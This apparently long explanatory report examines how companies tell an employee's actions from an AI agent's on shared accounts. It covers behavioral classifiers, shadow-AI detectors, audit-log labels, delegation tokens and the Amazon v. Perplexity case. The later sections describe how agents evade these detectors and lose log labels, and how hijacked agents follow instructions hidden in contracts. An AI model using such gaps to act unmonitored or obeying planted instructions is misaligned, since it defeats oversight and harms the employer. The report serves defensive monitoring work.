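People shared accounts with each other and with ordinary programs long before agents existed. Several administrators may use one powerful login, an engineer may sign in to a service account that normally runs automated jobs, and nurses on a hospital ward may use whichever login is already open. These are probably the best human parallels to an account shared with an agent, but none of the datasets above includes them. There also seem to be no measured detection rates for such accounts, so what follows is inference from other results.

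In the Unix training data, almost half of the different commands each had only one user. Those commands made up 3% of the log's entries, and the uniqueness method relies on such rare commands. If five administrators share an account, the monitor may learn each one's rare commands as normal for all five, as it did with the contract archive on the employee's account. It could then miss an administrator who starts doing a colleague's job without permission.

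On a service account, the program produces most of the activity, and the engineer uses the account only occasionally. If the program repeats the same few steps, the engineer's activity should stand out. But the alarm doesn't distinguish the engineer from a thief, and if the engineer used the account often, human activity would gradually become part of the baseline.

A shared clinical login may hardly distort the baseline, because nurses on the same ward do similar work at a similar pace. The main problem is attribution. Suppose six nurses share a login and one of them looks up a neighbor's medical record. The hospital can see that someone opened the record but not who, and whether the access was legitimate depends on whether that nurse was treating the patient. Even a perfect baseline for the account wouldn't identify the nurse.

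### Is an agent an insider?

Most of the security chiefs in the Trellix survey described earlier already count agents as insiders. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) defines an insider as a legitimate user, or a compromised account that the logs can't distinguish from one. Because this definition depends on access, an agent on an employee's account qualifies.

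Comparing an agent to an insider is useful as far as access goes. Neither needs to break in, and the account's permissions limit the damage either can do. A company that would not let a new contractor read every contract has the same reason to restrict an agent.

Insider-threat research is much less useful for understanding motive. Its detectors often look for signs of a human grievance or plan. In Song and Zheng's model, the emotional tone of what disgruntled administrators write has the largest weight, 35%. Other CERT insiders look for work at a competitor or copy files before they resign. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a contract isn't preparing to resign, and its behavior can change from one document to the next. Whether an AI system might develop harmful aims of its own is a separate question, but signals designed around unhappy employees would be poorly suited to answering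 it.

A person's normal pace isn't a reliable baseline for an agent either. A tenfold jump in file reading is suspicious in a person but ordinary for the contract-checking agent. Pace also varies among agents. When Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of simulated company on different language models, agents using OpenAI's model finished work at 19:48 on average, while those using DeepSeek's continued until 22:47. The DeepSeek agents sometimes kept revising documents they couldn't agree on. The OpenAI agents sent each other about seven times as many messages as the DeepSeek agents did. If a company switched its agent to another model, the account's hours and volume of activity could change even though the task and the employee stayed the same.

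The closest human equivalent to an agent misled by a deceptive document is probably the unintentional insider, a third type that Yu and colleagues include alongside the traitor and the masquerader. Unintentional insiders mean well but make a mistake or fall for a phishing message.

Monitors can easily overlook this type. Many reduce false alarms by waiting for several kinds of evidence, which works well against a determined attacker. In Kausar and colleagues' simulation, such a rule cut confirmed false positives from 33.7 per run to 0.2, although it took longer to confirm real threats. But Flynt's simulated company has a careless employee, Jordan, whose only offense is to leave a password or access key in the description of a code change. A rule that requires two warning signs never flags Jordan, so Flynt had to add a separate scan for exposed credentials. The two-sign rule would also miss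 an agent that pasted a key into a shared document.

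## Can behavior alone show whether the person or the agent is acting?

When a monitor has only file counts, a thief can avoid detection by working at the agent's normal pace. A website can also measure how long a visitor holds down each key, whether the page scrolls smoothly or in jumps, and what path the mouse takes to a button. People and agents currently do these things very differently, but using those differences to label each action on a shared account as the person's or the agent's is much harder.

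### A test with seven browsing agents

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared 56 undergraduates with seven browsing agents, which are AI systems that operate a web browser. Five are commercial: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source.

The researchers built a website where visitors booked a flight, put three keyboards costing under $50 in a shopping cart, or read a forum thread and posted a summary. Each visitor got a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who or what had produced every record. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split across the three tasks, and the students made 546.

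A script on the page collected 418 browser features that described the visitor's system, such as its screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. It also collected 50 behavioral features that described typing, scrolling and mouse use. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and used it to sort the rest into eight classes, one for each agent and one for the students.

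| Features | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Browser only | 0.82 |
| Behavior only | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The behavioral score amounts to roughly one mistake in 1,500 visits. It may slightly overstate accuracy, because a simple 80–20 split would probably put visits by the same student in both the training and test sets.

Browser features did worse because they mostly describe the computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude looked identical on the same Mac, so the classifier labeled all three as Atlas. The students used their own computers, so they were easier to tell apart from the agents than an employee would be from an agent running on the same laptop. Wang and colleagues warn that a person and an agent could share a browser fingerprint in practice, although this didn't happen in their data.

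### How the agents type, scroll and click

The clearest typing differences were in speed and consistency:

| Visitor | How text gets into a field | Average gap between keys | Average time a key is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typing | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Typing, but only the last 20 characters of long text | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | Typing | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | Typing | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
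| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field directly, but types if told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | – | 67 ms |
| Atlas and Comet | Trigger a paste without the usual shortcut | – | – |

Manus's key hold times had a standard deviation of half a millisecond, compared with 27 milliseconds for the students. Manus also held keys for about half as long as the students did, though that difference alone might pass for fast typing. People often press the next key before releasing the last one.

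The agents scrolled in jumps. Some went straight to the item they needed, probably because they read its location from the page's underlying code. Others moved down the page in short bursts, as if checking one screen at a time. Students generally scrolled for longer and less predictably, though ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther and for longer than they did on average.

Mouse movement distinguished people from agents most clearly. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to each target, while the students' pointers moved along continuous, curved paths.

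Other signals were weaker. The students deleted text about as often as Manus and Skyvern. Skyvern sometimes typed an answer, erased it and typed an equivalent one, and Manus pressed delete before filling in a field. The most important feature across all eight classes was whether the visitor pasted anything, but people paste too. The classifier did well because it combined many such signals.

### Why a shared session is harder

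Every visit in the experiment had only one actor, so Wang and colleagues did not test handovers, which are ordinary when a person and an agent share a browser. For example, the agent might fill in a form, stop while the employee enters a password, and then carry on.

Suppose the employee types 100 characters during a visit and Browser Use types 300. At the speeds measured in the experiment, the average gap between keystrokes would be about 34 milliseconds, which matches neither the employee nor the agent. An employee who moves the mouse while the agent works could also add human mouse movements to the agent's session. A pooled baseline has the same mixing problems, but over weeks instead of minutes.

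Dividing the visit into shorter pieces would help, but the classifier needs time to collect evidence. With behavior alone, its score leveled off after about three minutes, and most of the agents had typically finished the whole task by then. Browser features cut the wait to about one minute, but they would contribute little if the employee and the agent used the same browser.

When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioral classifier on two tasks and tested it on a third it hadn't seen, its F1 score fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flights. Adding browser features raised these scores to between 0.93 and 0.97, but again this partly reflects differences between the machines. The published scores don't show how many errors confused a student with an agent and how many confused one agent with another. Confusing two agents would matter much less to a company that only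 wants to know whether its employee was typing.

The study also compared the classifier with Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. Those tools fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself to Cloudflare, while the other six agents completed their tasks. The classifier recognized all seven. Relying on agents to identify themselves therefore misses many of them, but the comparison favored the classifier, which had been trained on those seven agents and has no class for any other. Future agents may also act more like people, which would weaken the signals that now separate them.

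Even a perfect version of this classifier would label a thief typing in the employee's session as human, because its human class covers all the students together. Browser Use is also free for anyone to run. If the employee and a thief both use it, their visits should look much the same, and the classifier would label both "Browser Use."

Many agents also never use a web page. The contract-checking agent might fetch files with a token, which leaves no keystrokes or mouse movements to measure. Their absence suggests that a program is acting, but it doesn't show which program or for whom.

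### The behavioral twin

*Detecting Shadow AI*, a November 2026 study of agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval, reaches a much less optimistic conclusion about identifying agents by their behavior, but it makes a different comparison. Wang and colleagues distinguished agents from people by how they used a web page, whereas this study tried to distinguish agents from other programs by what they did on the computer.

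The study divides what a detector can observe into identity and behavior. Identity covers anything that names a program or service, such as a product name, a publisher or a web address. Behavior covers the rest, including which program started which and how often each connects to the internet.

Two programs are behavioral twins if their behavior is the same and their identities differ. Suppose program *a* is an AI agent that repeatedly contacts a language model and runs commands. Program *b* is a plain script that contacts a software library at the same intervals and runs the same commands. If β stands for behavior and *f* for any detector that uses only behavior, then

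β(a) = β(b), so f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

The detector must flag both programs or neither. It will either raise a false alarm about the script or miss the agent.

The study rightly calls this statement trivial, but it identifies a real limit that also applies to web pages. Wang and colleagues attribute some of Skyvern's scrolling to the default settings of Playwright, a common tool for automating browsers. An ordinary script that uses Playwright may well scroll the same way. Their experiment included no such script, so it shows that behavior can distinguish agents from students, but not whether it can distinguish agents from automation without AI.

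The argument covers only exact twins. Real agents and scripts may differ in finer details, such as how a language model sends its answer in small pieces, or the delay between the end of an answer and the next command. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested detectors that used only the structure of programs and their connections, and it leaves detectors that use these finer details to future work.

### How the twins fared in a test

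The test ran on a single workstation, with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads. Most of the agents contacted a real model service every five seconds and ran a harmless command each time in a command window they kept open. They used an invalid key so that the service would do no work and bill nothing. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted ordinary services. Most of the others were routine developer jobs.

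The first behavioral rule flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had a secure web connection and had started a command window. The second applied the same test to every program. Agent Detector, the tool the study introduces, combined behavior with identity by checking whether the connection went to a known AI service. It also looked for AI tools in the computer's settings, installed software and usage history.

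| Detector | Agents caught, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioral rule for script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioral rule for all programs | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Each figure shows what happened in most of five runs. Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, which developers use every day to add code packages. On the workstation itself, the broader rule flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop program.

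Agent Detector's perfect result needs some qualification. It caught two of the agents in only three of five runs, and in a second set of runs with administrator rights it caught 11 of the 12. The researchers had corrected the tool after seeing earlier results on this test, so several of the cases were no longer new to it. They say the test has too few cases to rank the detectors, but it does show that the structural rules could not separate agents from their twins.

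In three further tests, Agent Detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, one that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan, and one inside a Linux system running on the Windows machine. It also had trouble with an agent that opened and closed its connection between requests, finding it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments.

The method depends partly on Windows' temporary record of recently contacted web addresses. For some AI services, an entry lasts only one to five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it open for an hour.

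A tool like this could detect that an agent was running on the employee's laptop at ten o'clock, which is useful, particularly if the employee never mentioned an agent. But it doesn't show which of the account's next 200 file openings were the agent's. A running agent may also be idle, since the study found AI services that ran in the background even when nobody was using them.

### Twitter accounts that were part human, part bot

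Social media had an earlier version of the mixed account. *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) classified accounts as human, bot or "cyborg", a mix of the two. For example, the owner of a cyborg account might occasionally chat with friends while a program posted news headlines in between.

The researchers collected data on more than 500,000 accounts and labeled 2,000 of each type by hand, usually after reading 60 or more posts. They left out accounts that were hard to classify, which probably made the test easier than real use would be.

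Their most informative single feature measured how predictable the time between posts was. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

Here P(x) is the share of waiting times, or sequences of waiting times, that have the value x. A program that always waits ten minutes has an entropy of zero. But a program that alternates between waits of 10 and 60 minutes would look as random as a coin toss if one counted only how often each wait occurs. Chu and colleagues therefore measured how uncertain the next wait remains once the earlier ones are known:

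H(next wait | earlier waits) = H(all the waits) − H(earlier waits)

For the alternating program this is 1 − 1 = 0, so its timing is completely predictable. Their final measure also corrects for short records, in which a long sequence that occurs only once can look predictable by accident. They applied it only to accounts with more than 100 posts.

Entropy alone classified 82.8% of the accounts correctly. The full system reached 96.0% by adding features such as spam content, the share of posts with links, and the application that sent each post. Mixed accounts were the hardest:

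- **Human accounts:** 1.4% misclassified as cyborgs.
- **Bot accounts:** 2.3% misclassified as cyborgs.
- **Cyborg accounts:** 3.3% misclassified as human and 5.1% as bots.

The system almost never confused a pure human account with a pure bot. Its mistakes on cyborgs came partly from owners who replied to followers by hand, which made the account's timing less regular and pushed the result toward human. An employee who used a shared account heavily could hide an agent's regular timing in the same way.

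Twitter also displayed the name of the application used for each post, which is more a record of how somebody posted than a pattern in their behavior. Accuracy fell to 88.9% without the application name and the share of links.

A larger limitation is that the system gave each account a single label. Such labels could help a company find agents that employees have not reported. But if the company already knows that an employee has an agent, the label "cyborg" adds nothing, because the monitor has to determine whether the employee or the agent opened each file.

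### Separating regular events from irregular ones

Statisticians who study network logs have come closer to labeling individual events. A log might show an email program contacting its server both automatically, every ten minutes, and when its user clicks "refresh." Price-Williams, Heard and Turcotte (2017) say in *Detecting Periodic Subsequences in Cyber Security Data* that most security datasets mix events this way and that separating them is essential to modeling normal behavior.

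Regular events can appear even when nobody is working. According to *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), which describes computer records from Los Alamos, these events often come from a computer renewing its credentials. *Spatiotemporal correlations of handset-based service usages* (2012), a study of phone use, looked for gap lengths that recurred suspiciously often between web visits, such as those caused by pages that refresh themselves. About a quarter of all events were removed because they produced such gaps.

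Heard, Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson, in *Filtering automated polling traffic in computer network flow data*, used Fourier analysis, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each possible interval. Their method labels all the traffic between two computers as automated if one interval stands out enough. The test is so sensitive that, in a later simulation, it gave a clear result when only 2% of the events were regular. Labeling the whole series as automated would then be wrong for the other 98%.

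Sanna Passino and Heard, in *Classification of periodic arrivals in event time data for filtering computer network traffic*, instead classify each event. They first find the interval *p* at which the automated events repeat, then convert the time *t* of every event into a position on a circle:

x = (2π / p) × (t mod p)

The term "t mod p" is the time since the start of the current interval. If the email program makes contact every ten minutes, the circle works like a clock face that takes ten minutes to go around. The program's contacts gather near one point, and the person's clicks spread around the whole circle. The combined pattern is a mixture:

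f(x) = θ × W(x) + (1 − θ) × 1/(2π)

W(x) is a normal distribution wrapped around the circle, the second part is a uniform distribution, and θ is the share of automated events. A standard fitting procedure estimates these quantities and the probability that each event is automated.

Suppose half the contacts are automated and their timing varies around the schedule with a standard deviation of five seconds. A contact exactly on schedule is 98% likely to be automated, one that is 15 seconds off is about 35% likely, and one that is 20 seconds off is less than 2% likely. The method would misclassify about 5% of the person's clicks because they fall close to the scheduled time, which is a good result for a method that uses only timestamps. Sanna Passino and Heard describe a version that also uses the time of day, since people tend to be active at certain hours.

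### Why a prompted agent doesn't look automated

This method separates regular events from irregular ones, and Sanna Passino and Heard note that the irregular group can include automated events as well as human ones. Most of an AI agent's actions probably belong in the irregular group.

A script that opens a contract every 18 seconds would be easy to find because its timing is regular. An agent that opens 200 contracts an hour averages the same interval, but its timing varies. It might spend 5 seconds on a one-page letter and a minute on a long lease. The intervals also depend on how quickly the model responds and what the agent decides to do next.

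The agent's starting time is misleading too, because the agent starts when the employee asks it to and so usually works within the employee's hours. Price-Williams and Heard (2017), in *Statistical Modelling of Computer Network Traffic Event Times*, found that human activity on a network comes in bursts, with one event making another soon afterward more likely. They tested several models on four weeks of connections from one computer, using a measure on which 0 is a perfect fit. A model that used only the usual daily and weekly pattern scored 0.67, and one that also included bursts scored 0.10.

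An agent that receives a request at 10:15 and then opens dozens of files fits that description quite well, because it produces a burst of activity during the working day. A filter that removes regular events would discard the email program's contacts but keep the agent's work along with the employee's. If the company then labeled everything left over as human, the employee's baseline would include the files the agent opened.

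When an agent runs at two every morning, only its start is predictable. The hundreds of actions that follow still have irregular gaps between them. The agent's speed may distinguish its work from the employee's more reliably than its rhythm does, as long as no thief works at the same speed.

None of these studies measured an account that a person shared with a modern AI agent. The Twitter accounts are the closest match, but most of the programs on them posted automatic updates instead of choosing their own next step. Applying the results to agents takes some inference, though it is easy to see why irregular timing would defeat a filter that looks for periodic activity.

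### The privacy cost of watching how people type

The most accurate method in this research is also the most intrusive. A company has to record how everyone types, including employees who have never used an agent, to find the visits in which an agent is typing. Wang and colleagues obtained their students' consent, disguised their internet addresses and turned off the scripts that collected identifying details. An employer can't anonymize its records this way if it wants to attribute actions to particular employees.

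The data can reveal more than whether a person is present. Wang and colleagues took some of their mouse and typing measurements from research on recognizing individuals. The same records could show how quickly somebody works, how often they correct themselves and when they take a break. A careless design that stores which keys were pressed, as well as their timing, will also collect passwords and private messages.

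*Detecting Shadow AI* describes a more restrained tool, which doesn't read prompts or file contents and removes passwords and keys from what it stores. Even so, according to the paper, an hourly record of active AI tools gradually becomes a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Designing such a tool therefore includes deciding how long to keep that record and who may search it.

The study also reviews European law on this kind of monitoring. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a legal basis for it and to collect only what its purpose requires. Employees' consent is rarely a sound basis, because they are seldom free to refuse. French law also requires employers to tell staff about a monitoring tool beforehand and, if they have at least 50 employees, to consult the works council. France's data protection authority generally considers permanent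 surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would do. If an agent's actions already carried a reliable label, a company would find it hard to justify recording everyone's keystrokes to tell those actions from a person's.

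## Can credentials and logs show who acted?

A company doesn't need to study keystrokes if its file service reliably records who opened each file. Most logs record a single name, however, and that name can stand for four different facts:

- **Authority:** whose permissions the action used.
- **Program:** which software carried out the action, if a person didn't.
- **Requester:** who asked for the work.
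- **Task:** which piece of work the action was part of.

When the employee opens a file by hand, one name is usually enough to show who acted, but an agent can use one person's access to carry out another person's request. Suppose a salesperson builds an agent inside the company's customer database and the agent runs on the salesperson's access, as Nudge Security often found among its customers. If a colleague then asks the agent for a list of overdue accounts, the log may show only the salesperson's name.

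A behavioral monitor mainly needs to know which program acted, because the agent's normal activity differs from the employee's. Someone investigating a theft needs all four facts.

### One download in three logs

Suppose the contract-checking agent downloads a lease. The log entry depends on how the agent got access (the entries here are invented and simplified):

| Log field | Borrowed browser session | Delegation token | Separate agent identity |
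|---|---|---|---|
| User | employee@example.com | employee@example.com | contract-agent@example.com |
| Actor | No such field | contract-agent@example.com | Same as user |
| Software | Chrome on the employee's laptop | Contract agent | Contract agent |
| Action | Downloaded lease-114.pdf | Downloaded lease-114.pdf | Downloaded lease-114.pdf |

The first entry is identical to the one the employee would produce by hand. It correctly shows whose authority was used, but anyone who reads it as a record of who acted will be wrong.

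The delegation token comes from an internet standard known as RFC 8693. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways for a program to act for a person. Under impersonation, the program gets a token that identifies only the person, and services can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token names both. The exchange works like this:

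1. The agent sends the company's authorization server one token that identifies the employee and another that identifies the agent.
2. The server checks both tokens and, if company policy allows, issues a new one that contains both names.
3. The agent presents the new token to the file service.

The part of the new token that matters here is short:

```
{
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "contract-agent@example.com" }
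}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) claim identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" claim identifies the actor. The employee's own token can also contain a "may_act" claim, which identifies in advance who may act for the employee.

This only works if several systems cooperate. If the agent sends only the employee's token, the result is impersonation. The server also doesn't have to issue a token with two names. The standard defines the token but not the log, so the file service has to copy the actor's name into its records. Otherwise, the entry will look like the one from the borrowed session.

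A company that gives the agent a separate identity needs none of this, but it does need another field or log to show who asked for the work. None of the three entries identifies the task.

### What AWS, Microsoft and GitHub record

Some large services now mark agent activity in their logs. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes a sample entry for a file download by an agent. At the security company Red Canary, Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, traces an email that an agent identity sent on a user's behalf in May 2026. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists the main fields for agents that work on software code. The three services record different parts of the answer:

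| Fact | AWS | Microsoft | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The developer's role | The user's account | Not among the main fields |
| Program | The tool server the agent used | The agent's ID | A flag that the actor is an AI agent |
| Requester | No separate field | No separate field | The person who initiated the event |
| Task | No field in this entry | No field in this entry | An ID for the agent's session |

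The AWS mark comes from a server that AWS runs using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. If an agent downloads a file through such a server, the log entry shows the developer's role and adds "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com" in a field called "invokedBy". AWS inserts the mark itself, so the caller can't forge it. A company can also base rules on the mark, for example by letting developers delete files but refusing the same command when it comes through the server.

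The mark is missing if the agent reaches AWS by another route. Coding agents can usually run commands on the command line, and AWS warns that those commands go straight to its services with the developer's own credentials, so the log shows an ordinary entry for the developer. A company also has to turn on a type of logging called data events to capture the marked calls.

Companies that run their own MCP server must program it to attach a tag. The tag appears in the log entry for the start of a session, so an investigator has to match session names to find the downloads that followed.

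Microsoft's logs have an "agentType" field, but Microsoft files agent events under older categories. Some appear as application events, and the activity of an agent with its own user account appears as user events. A monitor that sorts identities by category could therefore apply its checks for people to an agent. Software that collects these logs through Microsoft's API also has to send an extra header to receive the value that marks an agent's user account.

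Graeber had to combine three logs to explain one email with the subject "Here is your invoice". The mail log listed both the agent and the user, but the network address in it belonged to Microsoft. A second log had the real address, and a third had the agent's name and details of the sign-in. Even then, he had to infer from two fields that the agent had acted on the user's behalf, because Microsoft doesn't state this directly. A monitor that reads only the mail log would learn the wrong location for the account.

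GitHub's record is the most direct of the three, since it includes a flag for agents, the person who initiated the event and, for work done in an agent session, a session ID. Its coverage depends on the version of GitHub and how people use it. For companies that host GitHub themselves, the GitHub documentation for version 3.19 lists the agent flag for a sample event, but the documentation for version 3.15 does not. GitHub probably also records no sign of an agent when one submits code from a developer's laptop with the developer's own key.

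### Signed requests on the open web

A company can require its own agents to use a marked route, but a public website also receives visits from unknown agents. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, would let those agents identify themselves. As in Visa's protocol for shopping agents, the operator signs each web request with its key, and the website checks the signature.

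A signature is much better evidence of who sent a request than the browser name, which any program can copy. It shows that the sender could use the operator's key. The website still has to identify the customer from the login, and the signature doesn't show what the customer asked the agent to do.

The main weakness is that signing is voluntary. An unsigned request could come from a person, an agent whose operator doesn't sign, or a thief. A website could refuse all unsigned requests, but that would shut out its human customers, whose browsers don't sign requests. Operators may have a reason not to sign, since some merchant websites in the test turned away automated visitors that identified themselves.

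Agents that run inside a customer's own browser are still harder to tell apart from the customer. The browser would have to sign the agent's requests and leave the customer's unsigned, even when the two take turns on the same page. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerned an agent of this kind.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI agent called the Assistant. Customers logged in to Amazon with their own passwords and told the Assistant to browse and buy things. Amazon complained that the Assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in violation of Amazon's terms of service, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Amazon therefore had no declared label to distinguish the Assistant's visits from those of a customer using an ordinary browser.

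Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued. The court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, regardless of what the customers had permitted.

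On August 4, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, and it based this on how the Assistant works:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
2. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the page.
3. The customer's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

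Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the defendant's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine, and the court considered that difference important. The law also applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent.

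The decision covers only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and the case went back to the district court. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Amazon can still bring contract or tort claims (torts are civil wrongs such as negligence) and regulate its customers through its terms of service. The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose company contacts Amazon's servers directly.

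### Why the court's answer can't label the log

Amazon's monitor should not treat the Assistant's clicks as the customer's. A monitor compares activity with a norm, and the customer's past browsing is a poor guide to how the Assistant will browse. The ruling doesn't change this, because the court decided only whose access it was under two laws.

The route an agent's instructions take can affect who legally accessed a site without much affecting the agent's behavior. If Perplexity moved the browser from the customer's computer to its own servers, a court might well decide that Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon. Yet the agent could open the same pages in the same order, and its behavioral baseline might barely change. Conversely, a company could replace the model behind an agent and greatly change the agent's speed and hours, while the customer remained the person accessing the site.

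Logs therefore need separate fields for the responsible person and the program. A company can then hold the customer to the terms of service and still compare the agent with other agents. If there is only one field, whichever one the company enters will be wrong for one of these purposes.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, published McCarthy's post on his blog and added comments that raise the question of who is responsible if Perplexity isn't the one accessing Amazon. Responsibility may fall on Perplexity's customers, even those who never saw which buttons the Assistant clicked.

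### What goes wrong with labels

Agents produce so many actions that even if only a small share lose their labels, those can make up much of what appears to be the employee's activity. Suppose the employee's account is used for 100 hours, 30 of them by the agent, and the employee opens 1,400 files while the agent opens 6,000. If one in ten of the agent's actions goes through the command line and loses its label, 600 agent actions will look like the employee's. That is 30% of the 2,000 actions that appear to be the employee's.

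- Employee's files: 70 hours × 20 = 1,400
- Agent's unmarked files: 30 hours × 200 × 10% = 600
- Agent's share of the unmarked record: 600 / 2,000 = 30%

A monitor might miss the agent's unmarked files because they arrive at 20 an hour, the employee's normal rate. A company should therefore treat "no agent label" as "unknown" unless it has blocked the routes that let the agent act without a label.

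Labels can also be too coarse. The "invokedBy" field in the AWS entry names the server, so two agents that use the same server get the same label. Other AWS records can help separate them. The AWS documentation for the server describes a log of tool calls with a session ID and an exact copy of each request. If the agent signed in through OAuth, an investigator can also trace its activity to a particular client application. But someone has to connect these records before the monitor learns from them.

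GitHub's usage reports had a similar problem until August 2026 because they combined the activity of all agents, according to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* (2026). The reports now list each recognized agent app separately and identify it by a stable ID, because display names can change. A monitor that relied on display names would have to relearn an app's normal behavior after a rename.

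Some labels get lost as work passes from one system to another. Suppose the contract-checking agent asks a translation agent to fetch the lease. Under RFC 8693, a token can name the translation agent as the current actor and the contract-checking agent as an earlier one. The standard requires the file service to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access, but a monitor can still use their names.

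The standard doesn't ensure that the whole list survives. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that it has no common rules for preserving and checking the path through several exchanges. They propose six formats, some of which deliberately reveal only part of the path. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that different kinds of token also have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor or its type. Both documents are drafts submitted to the IETF.

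An intruder who copies the agent's token can also appear in the log under the agent's label, because the bearer tokens described in RFC 8693 work for anyone who holds them. For a monitor with separate baselines, this could be worse than having no label. In the earlier example, the stolen token would raise the intruder's limit from 35 files an hour to 260.

The AWS mark has the same limitation even though callers can't forge it. It shows that a request came through the MCP server, not that an AI model decided to send it. A thief with the developer's credentials could presumably send commands through the server and get a genuine agent mark, or send them directly and look like the developer.

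Graeber's test email illustrates this. The log names an agent, Agent001, but also shows that the request came from PowerShell, a tool for typing commands and running scripts. Graeber describes capturing the authorization code himself and using it to request a token, so a person was apparently using the agent's identity. Even if every field in the log is accurate, an investigator could wrongly conclude that an AI model wrote the email.

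A hijacked agent causes a different problem, because its label is correct. If an agent follows hidden instructions in a contract to copy files, the label correctly identifies the agent as the one that copied them, on the employee's authority and during the employee's task. The label lets the monitor compare the copying with the agent's baseline, but it can't show that the instructions came from the contract.

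### What standards bodies recommend

Current guidance consistently recommends giving agents their own identities. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, requires companies to model agents as distinct identities with their own accountability. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends giving agents unique identifiers and credentials and binding these to the identity of the user or system that operates the agent.

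NIST has not yet produced the detailed guide that a company would need to build this. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project to show how existing standards could distinguish agents from people and link each agent's actions to its identity. The paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a November conference talk, still refers to it as a planned project.

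The proposal covers agents inside organizations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would help the employer with a contract-checking agent sooner than it would help a shop dealing with unknown agents.

In September, NIST (2026) addressed a narrower problem by publishing final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover how agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens. Better protection makes it harder for a thief to use an agent's label, but it can't supply a label that a service never recorded.

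### "The agent did it"

Suppose someone sends 40 contracts from the employee's account to an outside address, and the employee blames the agent. If the agent worked in the employee's browser session, the log shows the employee's name either way, so neither the company nor an honest employee can use it to prove who sent them.

A reliable agent label can show that the agent sent the contracts, but not why. The employee may have told the agent to send them, the agent may have misunderstood a reasonable request, or it may have followed instructions hidden in a file. The actions could look the same in all three cases, so an investigator also needs to know what the employee asked for and what the agent read before it acted.

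Those records are often incomplete. The AWS log of tool calls shows the agent's requests to AWS, which may differ from what the employee asked the agent to do. Cantina, a security company, notes that GitHub's audit log omits the prompts people send locally to its Copilot assistant. GitHub is testing a feature that streams the text of Copilot requests and responses to some enterprise customers, which could fill part of this gap. It would also give an employer a detailed record of what its staff type to Copilot, so the privacy objections to keystroke monitoring apply to it.

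Employees could also abuse the agent label. Someone who knows that the company investigates agent activity less strictly could run a command through the agent's route and blame the agent afterward. The company should therefore check how the session began and whether the action fits the request, rather than treat the label as proof that the agent acted.

### The employee who gets the blame

The opposite error, blaming an employee for what an agent did, may be easier to make because many logs record everything under the employee's name by default. An employee whose agent copied the wrong files could become a suspect, like Chris in the simulated attack described earlier. If the agent ran on the employee's own laptop, the employee would have a harder time pointing to an unfamiliar device.

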